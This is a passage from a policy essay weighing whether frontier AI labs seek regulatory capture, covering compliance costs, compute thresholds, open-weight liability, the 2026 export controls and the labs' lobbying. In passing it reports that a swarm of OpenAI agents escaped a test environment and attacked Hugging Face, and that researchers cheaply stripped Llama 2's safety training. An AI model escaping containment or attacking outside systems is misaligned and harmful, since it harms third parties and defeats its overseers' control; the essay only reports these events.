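Good estimates of compliance costs are scarce. One of the few for a frontier threshold comes from the US Commerce Department, which proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 to carry out the 2023 executive order. The department expected the rules to affect at most 15 companies and to take 5,000 hours of work a year in total. At $200 an hour, the whole industry would have paid $1 million a year. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is about $67,000 each, or 0.05 per cent of the cost of a $139 million training run.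 If one company had paid the full amount, it would have been 0.7 per cent.

AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls such official estimates notoriously unreliable, and this one covers the reporting but not the safety tests that a company would report on. A much higher figure can allow for both problems. If a developer needed 20 full-time staff at $400,000 each, it would spend $8 million a year. That is 0.08 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 1.6 per cent for one that has just passed SB 53's $500 million threshold. The smaller company would spend 20 times the share of its revenue, as the fixed-cost model predicts, but a cost of that size would probably not drive it out of the market.

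The EU Act has no revenue test, so a start-up that had just spent $14 million on a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to spend the same $8 million on compliance staff, more than half the cost of the run. The Commission's code of practice allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply, so the true figure should be lower, but the effect claim is clearly stronger in Europe than in California.

It is stronger still for a part of the EU Act that has nothing to do with frontier models. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses such as hiring need a formal quality management system, whatever the size of the model. In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. IBM and Ng recommended rules about uses as the alternative to licensing, and such rules can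 apply to very small firms.

### How many developers cross the line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. Most were giants such as Google, Meta and ByteDance, but two were start-ups, Mistral and Inflection, the kind of company the capture argument is about. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of these numbers are rough. Where a company kept its training details secret, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. It also found 22 more models that might have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

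Brookings, another Washington think tank, estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. It also says no model had yet reached 10²⁶, which conflicts with Epoch AI's list. Either way, the law initially covered very few companies.

That number will grow if the threshold stays where it is. Training compute for frontier language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, according to a summary by Epoch AI. At that rate, a company that always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute crosses any fixed threshold about 17 months after the leader does. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030.

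In a separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute that developers would use for training, then divided it among large and small models in the proportions they had observed from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90 per cent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148).

There would be fewer companies than models, however. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list averaged nearly three per developer, and at that ratio 165 models would mean about 60 developers worldwide, some of them in China. Sacks was therefore right that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would reach more and more companies, but on these numbers it would take far longer than a few years to "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His warning would be more plausible if a law also covered companies that modify other people's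 models, which Kumar and Manning didn't count.

One solution is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer's duties would then depend on how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret. California chose a yearly review instead. The state's Department of Technology must consider how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and take input from the open-source community as well as industry, according to Goodwin (2025). The department can only recommend changes, so if the threshold starts to cover small companies, it will keep covering them until the legislature acts. In the EU, officials can change the threshold themselves.

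### Whether compute measures danger

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objects to compute thresholds for a different reason, arguing that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to how dangerous a model is. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outscored Falcon 180B, released less than a year earlier, even though Falcon took about five times as much compute to train, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Better data and training methods can make up for size, and so can using more compute when a model answers a question, which doesn't count as training. Hooker suggests thresholds that adjust as models change, combined with other measures of risk.

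Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which trained smaller models than the leading companies. She therefore had an interest in the subject, though not an obvious one, because high thresholds exempt companies like Cohere. Her case grew stronger in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a strong model built on one that took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

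Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the best defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and shouldn't decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They would use it as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure against records of chips and cloud services. Because compute costs money, the filter also spares companies with small budgets.

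Testing every model for dangerous abilities would measure danger more directly, but every developer, including the small ones, would have to pay for the tests. The effect of Hooker's criticism on competition therefore depends mostly on how legislators respond. If they conclude that small models can be dangerous too and lower the threshold, the law will cover the companies that the threshold was meant to exempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A law that met his objection could have been much harder on start-ups.

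### Responsibility for other people's changes

The strongest objection from open-weight developers is that a safety law may hold them responsible for what strangers do with their models. SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have remained responsible for versions that someone else fine-tuned (trained further on new data), unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $42 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

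Making a model dangerous costs far less. Gade, Lermen and colleagues showed in *BadLlama* (2023) that they could strip the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer that has published a model's weights may never hear about such a change.

Supporters of SB 1047 fairly answered that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that people could already sue a careless developer for negligence. But nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a release that can't be undone. If a court decided that no precaution was enough, the duty would amount to a ban on releasing the weights. Most supporters would have welcomed that result for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but a cautious company's lawyers would probably have advised it to keep the weights private even if it was uncertain whether the model was that dangerous.

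Only developers that spent over $100 million on a single model faced this risk, which in 2024 meant Meta and perhaps a few others. But thousands of smaller companies and universities build on weights that others paid to train. If Meta had stopped releasing its best models, these companies and universities would have lost something valuable even though the bill didn't cover them, and a count of covered companies would not have included that loss.

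| Rule | Models that someone else has modified | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No specific rule | No limit on release, but the Commerce Department had to study the subject |
| EU AI Act | A company that modifies a model takes on duties for its changes if they use more than a third of the original compute | Exempt from some paperwork, but not above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| SB 1047 | Original developer stays responsible below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP or $10 million of fine-tuning | No exemption, though the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled |
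| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Fine-tuning counts towards 10²⁶ FLOP | Same disclosures as closed models |

SB 53 largely removed the problem. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't make a developer liable for misuse further down the line, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). An open-weight developer has to describe its risks and precautions in public, as a closed one does. SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training and any later fine-tuning, and it isn't clear whether a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model inherits that model's total. If it does, it would have to publish reports on a model it didn't build, though it would still escape the heavier duties unless it had $500 million in revenue.

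### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

SB 53 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on competition. The best evidence from a comparable industry concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts how organisations collect and use personal data.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users. The loss of new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. Using a model of demand and entry, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the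 long run, not counting any gain in privacy. They had no similar group of apps unaffected by the law to compare against, so the result depends heavily on the timing of the changes.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the law took effect. Within a week, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, and a standard index of concentration rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

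Both studies support the effect claim in its general form, since a law with a respectable purpose reduced entry in one market and favoured giants in another, at least for a time. The size of these effects shouldn't carry over to SB 53, because the GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' data, including a student with a free app, whereas a company can build and sell AI products for years without coming near 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison with the GDPR is somewhat closer for the EU Act, which has a lower threshold, and would be closer still for a rule with no threshold.

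Small AI companies could lose customers as the small website suppliers did, even if a high threshold exempts them from the rules. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because they could share the blame for a supplier's mistakes, and a well-known name seemed safer. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a lab with a long published safety framework to a start-up that the law doesn't require to have one. The start-up could publish a framework voluntarily, but it would then bear part of the cost that the exemption was meant to spare it.

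### The export controls of summer 2026

In June 2026 the American government took two of the world's most advanced models off the market, a step that none of the American texts above provided for. Both models belonged to Anthropic, the company Sacks had accused of capturing the government.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would review frontier models. The order stated that it did not create a licence, and Just Security argued that it couldn't lawfully have done so without authority from Congress. But export-control law already let the Commerce Department restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. On 12 June the department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners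 inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company said it had to switch both models off for every customer.

The government had a safety reason for the controls. Mythos had shown a striking ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). But the government and Anthropic had also been fighting in court for months over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, so it is hard to tell how much of the government's motive was caution and how much was hostility. Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls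 Directive”* (2026). The department lifted them on 30 June, after 18 days.

OpenAI was also affected, though less severely. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news", and RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release in early July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary scheme had become an involuntary licensing regime.

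The capture argument predicts that government control over releases will protect the leading labs. In this case, it delayed both labs, while a start-up with a weaker model could continue as before. Developers of open-weight models were also in a stronger position than usual. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so an order to withdraw it would achieve little.

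Still, 18 days is a short time, and a discretionary system could favour large companies once they had learned to work with it. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, fears that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Such a system would resemble the old Civil Aeronautics Board much more than a published safety test. It would reward companies for good relations with the White House, which OpenAI could cultivate more easily than a start-up.

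The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. A founder in California can use the thresholds in the state's law, 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million, to work out when it will apply to her company. She can't do that for the federal framework, while the labs that negotiate their releases with the government have at least some idea of what it wants.

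## Lobbying record: what the labs asked for when laws were being written

The best test of the motive claim is what each company did while legislators were writing the rules.

### What each motive predicts

A company seeking regulatory capture would support binding rules that burden its competitors more than itself. It would also resist exemptions for small developers, because these remove most of the advantage. A company that only wants to avoid costs would oppose binding rules, or ask for weaker ones if it couldn't stop them. A company that sincerely fears the technology would support rules that cost it money or freedom, even if they don't hurt its competitors.

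| Motive | Strict rule for every developer | Strict rule for the largest labs only | No binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Support | Little reason to support | Press for a rule |
| Avoiding costs | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Sincere concern | Support if it reduces the danger | Support if it reduces the danger | Press for a rule |

A company can back a strict rule for everyone out of sincere concern or in pursuit of regulatory capture. Its position on a rule that covers only the largest labs is therefore better evidence of its motive.

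A company's position on a bill does not always reveal its motive. A sincere company may oppose a rule it thinks useless, and a company that wants to save money may back a mild rule to prevent a strict one. Some companies, like Philip Morris, mainly want to look responsible. One letter to a governor is therefore weak evidence of motive, but a pattern over several years and several bills is stronger evidence.

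### OpenAI in Brussels

OpenAI's lobbying record starts in Europe in 2022, before it released ChatGPT. EU legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk", which would have brought duties such as documentation and human oversight. In June OpenAI told European Commission officials that it was worried about this possibility. In September it sent them a paper arguing that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. TIME obtained the documents through freedom-of-information requests and reported on them in June 2023. By then the European Parliament had adopted a text that gave developers of such models a separate set of duties instead of classifying the models as high-risk.

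This lobbying looks much more like an attempt to avoid costs than an attempt at regulatory capture. High-risk status would have applied to OpenAI's smaller competitors too, and OpenAI could easily have paid for the quality management system it required. So a company planning to use regulation as a barrier had some reason to welcome the proposal. But in 2022 OpenAI was still a challenger to Google, and challengers rarely want barriers, so the episode is weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted once it led the market.

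Altman's request for a licensing agency came eight months after the September paper. Eight days after making it, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, and he withdrew the threat two days later. These positions are consistent if OpenAI wanted light rules for GPT-3 and strict ones for much more powerful models. A spokesperson told TIME that the company supported the separate category for general-purpose models. If OpenAI did want strict rules for powerful models, it should have backed them once a legislature wrote some, as California did in 2024.

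### California's bills and federal pre-emption

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other ways to comply, didn't endorse | Had asked for relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed | Didn't endorse | Reportedly lobbied for it |
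| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step | Reportedly lobbied for it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Supported |

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill required large labs only to do what they had already promised, such as testing for catastrophic risks. If he was right, complying would have added little to OpenAI's costs.

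OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, but that alone doesn't refute the capture argument, because the bill exempted small developers and so offered the big labs little protection from them. Two other facts are stronger evidence against the argument. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though it would have hurt Meta, the largest American publisher of open weights, more than it hurt them. And none of the three is known to have asked legislators to lower the bill's threshold to cover smaller competitors, as a lab that wanted a barrier could have done.

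Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed new agency and limited what the state could do to a developer before a disaster happened. Legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain.

A company hoping to capture a regulator would have wanted to keep the agency, while one thinking only of its costs would have joined the other labs in opposition. Sincere concern explains the August letter well but the July amendments less well. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic was cautious in those years because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so early laws risked imposing pointless duties while missing the real threats. That is plausible, but a company that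 simply wanted a weaker bill would give the same reason.

Some of the labs' employees disagreed with their employers. More than a hundred current and former staff of the leading companies signed a statement supporting SB 1047. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

SB 53 required much less. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, before it became law. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, granted that the law made allowances for start-ups but warned that it could still entrench the biggest companies. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so it gave up little by supporting the law. But OpenAI, Google and Meta also published frameworks, and none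 of them worked to pass it. The revenue test also makes Anthropic's support hard to explain as an attempt to burden start-ups.

The companies disagreed most clearly over pre-emption, the replacement of state laws by federal law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. That May the House passed a ten-year freeze on the enforcement of state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing senators to support it. Amodei argued against the freeze in the New York Times and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

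Wanting one national rule is not suspicious in itself, since a small company can hardly follow fifty different ones. But the ten-year freeze would have suspended state laws without replacing them, which would have been no use to a company seeking a licensing barrier.

The dispute then moved into election campaigns. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favour strict state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

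OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding the same campaign as the investment firm whose co-founder had accused big AI companies of wanting a cartel. Brockman's donation was personal and didn't commit the company, but it would be odd for the president of a lab that wanted licensing to spend his own money on defeating politicians who might introduce it.

### Influence towards weaker rules

Most of this lobbying sought fewer or milder rules, the outcome that most worried the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024. The experts also described how companies exert influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. Nine described companies managing information, for example by choosing what to tell officials about their models' abilities. Seven mentioned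 influence through the news media, and seven mentioned officials who defer to industry figures because of their status.

These numbers measure how many experts mentioned a channel, and a channel that everyone mentions may still change few laws. Seventeen people can't represent everyone who works on AI policy, and they were describing what they believed companies did. Wei and colleagues studied only the United States and finished before the political committees existed. Agenda-setting is still a problem for the three-way test, because a company that keeps a proposal from being written never has to take a public position on it.

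*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety work to resist regulation in two ways. In "avoidance", a company uses a protective technique to place its activities outside an existing law. For example, it might train a model on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and then argue that privacy rules no longer apply. In "change", a company develops its own evaluations and alignment methods (ways to make a model behave as intended), and regulators come to rely on these voluntary standards instead of writing rules.

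If Yew and Judge are right, a lab can benefit from talking about danger in a way that doesn't involve licences. It warns of a risk, shows that it is already dealing with it, and concludes that the government doesn't need to. OpenAI's offer of voluntary cooperation in exchange for pre-emption is close to this. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which President Trump gave his blessing to a basic framework for the leading companies to regulate themselves.

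Yew and Judge analyse how these techniques can benefit a company, which is weaker evidence of why the company adopted them. A safety test may both reduce danger and discourage legislation. Voluntary practices can also lead to law, as the labs' safety frameworks did in SB 53.

### Anthropic's proposals in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared advanced models to airliners and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release that failed safety tests. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the accompanying legislative framework. Developers above a threshold would hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop them from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic also suggested eventually replacing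 compute thresholds with ones based on a model's abilities, since dangerous models will probably need less compute. The rules could then cover smaller developers.

Anthropic's models were among the most capable, so a power to block releases would have applied to it early. By requesting that power, the company risked having its own models blocked. It experienced the effect of such a power the same month, when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models under export-control law.

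Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His plan had three steps:

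- every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once and asked governments to require of the others
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones

Altman said within hours that he agreed, and OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can easily cite that phrase as evidence for their claim, but it also describes an ordinary problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

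On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its terms differ noticeably from what Anthropic had said in public. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) summarise the draft.

| Subject | Anthropic's published proposals | Draft bill of October 2026 |
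|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The government, after an outside assessment | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Grounds | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research | Foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, loss of control or a cyberattack |
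| Evaluators | No financial ties to the developer, with a system to assign them | Register with the department, and the lab may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| State laws | No pre-emption unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal | Pre-empts state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

The draft therefore failed Anthropic's own condition for pre-emption. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft had no standards or licences for evaluators, so the lawyer Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Under the draft, the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer,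 its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim also considered parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on security and on models that escape control.

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious government. The summer's events make that plausible, and a judge is a sensible safeguard against officials who might favour one company over another. But that motive doesn't explain why evaluators should need no qualifications. Anthropic had also asked California in 2024 to limit what the state could do before a disaster, so its June proposal now looks like an exception to an older pattern.

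Sacks had attacked the draft for the opposite reason, arguing that its threshold would eventually catch too many companies. He and the safety advocates could both be right. A law that made many middle-sized developers pay for audits, while making it very hard to stop any model, would come closer to the capture argument's prediction than anything else Anthropic has supported. A revenue test like California's would remove most of that concern. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

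In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors without human help), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei said Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards following these principles. He still thought a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

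In the November essay, Amodei also explains why Anthropic wants to lead the market. Under his "Race to the Top" theory, if a successful company adopts careful practices, others copy them to attract staff and customers, and this works better the further ahead the company is. He gives the example of recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice and tell the employers they turned down. The mechanism is plausible, but it means that almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially can count as good for safety, which makes it very hard to separate the company's commercial motives from its safety motives by looking at its conduct.

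### Permission to slow down together

The second step of Amodei's September plan faces a legal obstacle. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly looks like one. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Felstead's earlier *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argued that fear of antitrust action could deter even clearly useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

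AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, and the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had already tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Ashley Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). In late September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of having already made an illegal agreement, with paying subscribers as the alleged victims, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

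The request for an agreement to slow down is hard to interpret. Suppose two labs each spend $15 billion a year on training new models, mainly to stop customers from leaving for the other. If only one cuts its spending to $10 billion, it saves $5 billion but loses customers. If both cut, each saves $5 billion and keeps its customers. A lab would therefore need to ask for the same agreement whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or only wanted to save the $5 billion.

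But the agreement alone would not keep anyone out. A third company that hadn't signed could go on spending $15 billion and catch up, just as new refiners would have come for a share of the cash in Stigler's example. The agreement would protect its signers from competition only if the law also slowed the companies outside it. That makes the doubts of Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, more pointed than the administration's slogan. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions. But a sincere plan to slow the frontier would also need both, because it would achieve little if outsiders could ignore it.

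Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors in November whether companies need an exemption at all, and offered as one possible answer that existing law can already recognise genuine and narrowly designed safety cooperation.

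The terms of an exemption would be better evidence of the labs' motives than the request for one. Labs that wanted only safety could accept an exemption that covered training speed and test results but not prices or customers, expired after a year or two, and let officials sit in on every meeting. If labs refused those conditions, the cartel explanation would become much more likely.

### The critics' tests of sincerity

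In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says. But he argues that Amodei's concern always gives way to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was not worried enough to delay its stock market listing. He says Amodei has consistently asked only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt tests and audits it already performs. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law aggressively. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent without government penalties behind them.

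The point about existing practices is a good one, but such a rule would most hurt other giants that do less testing, not the start-ups usually cited in the capture argument. "Consistently" is also too strong, because the June proposal would have let the government stop Anthropic's own releases, and opposing the freeze on state laws left the company exposed to rules it didn't control.

Delaying the listing would have been a costly but ambiguous sign of concern. Amodei needs money to stay in front, by his own theory, so a sincere believer in the "Race to the Top" might list the company just as quickly as a cynic.

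Cohere is a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of making AI safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Cohere competes with those companies, but its concern is still reasonable, because a smaller competitor has the most to lose if the leading companies write the common standards.

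Amodei had answered such criticism in August, after Sacks repeated his charge. According to Fortune, he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training costs, which is a fair description of SB 53. He also said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues instead that a power to block unsafe releases would restrict open models, and compares it to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. Anthropic did little to reassure such critics in July, when it was the only major AI company not to sign Nvidia's letter supporting open weights (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source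 AI*).

Jake Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, proposed the most direct test in *An open letter to Dario* (2026). He says he believes Amodei is sincere and asks him to call for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold expects the labs to shape any complicated rule to their advantage, and a one-sentence rule would give them less to manipulate. It would also slow the labs down, presumably because anyone could sell access to a model that cost them billions to train, so they would have less money to train the next one.

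The proposal is clever and would certainly cost Anthropic a great deal, but it is a poor test of sincerity because a sincere person would fail it. Someone who thinks that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen has a strong reason not to publish its weights, so Amodei would refuse whether he was sincere or not. Gold's law would also exempt models that a company keeps for itself. A lab could therefore withhold its best model from the public and use it to develop the next, which is the outcome Howard feared from licensing. Amodei doesn't appear to have replied to Gold, though his August remarks suggest that he would say no.

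A better test would be whether the labs support a rule that costs them money without increasing the danger they say they fear. A large fee on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, paid only by companies with more than $500 million in revenue, would slow the leaders and exempt start-ups. A lab that wanted protection from competitors would have no reason to support it.

### One company at a time

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compared the main policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. By autumn 2026, the five companies disagreed about almost everything that matters to the capture argument, including whether the government should be able to stop a model's release.

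Meta's record is the easiest to judge, and it doesn't fit capture at all. Meta rejects review before release and says that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. It would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues. These positions and its opposition to SB 1047 fit a desire to avoid costs about as well as they fit a sincere belief that the dangers are small.

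Google proposes a new body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify its own compliance, and officials would have no general power to refuse. One would expect this from a company that wants to avoid costs and thinks some regulation is coming. The body could still disadvantage newcomers if the largest companies, as its main funders, came to write its standards.

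Microsoft seems to have been the most favourable to licensing. In a 2023 document cited by Pielemeier and colleagues, it asked for licences for advanced models and for the data centres that train them. This was the closest any of the established giants came to requesting a barrier to entry, but Microsoft dropped the idea when the politics changed, and by 2025 its president, Brad Smith, had turned against preapproval.

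OpenAI wants the federal testing centre to become the government's main body for checking models, but doesn't address whether the centre should be able to halt a release. It now says that every state law should require independent audits, a safety framework and incident reports, and it treats state laws as steps towards a national standard. This is a real change from March 2025, when it asked for relief from state rules. The change came after several states had passed such laws and OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, so either self-protection or genuine alarm could explain it. Altman's 2023 testimony remains the best evidence that OpenAI ever sought a licensing barrier, but its lobbying before and afterwards mostly sought looser rules.

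The same test applies to Andreessen Horowitz, though it is an investor rather than a frontier lab. It fought SB 1047, criticised SB 53 despite the bill's allowances for start-ups, and paid for a campaign against politicians who wanted state rules. An investor worried only about barriers to newcomers could have accepted a law that exempted nearly all of them. The firm's record suggests it also wants to avoid regulation of large companies that it has invested in or that its start-ups depend on.

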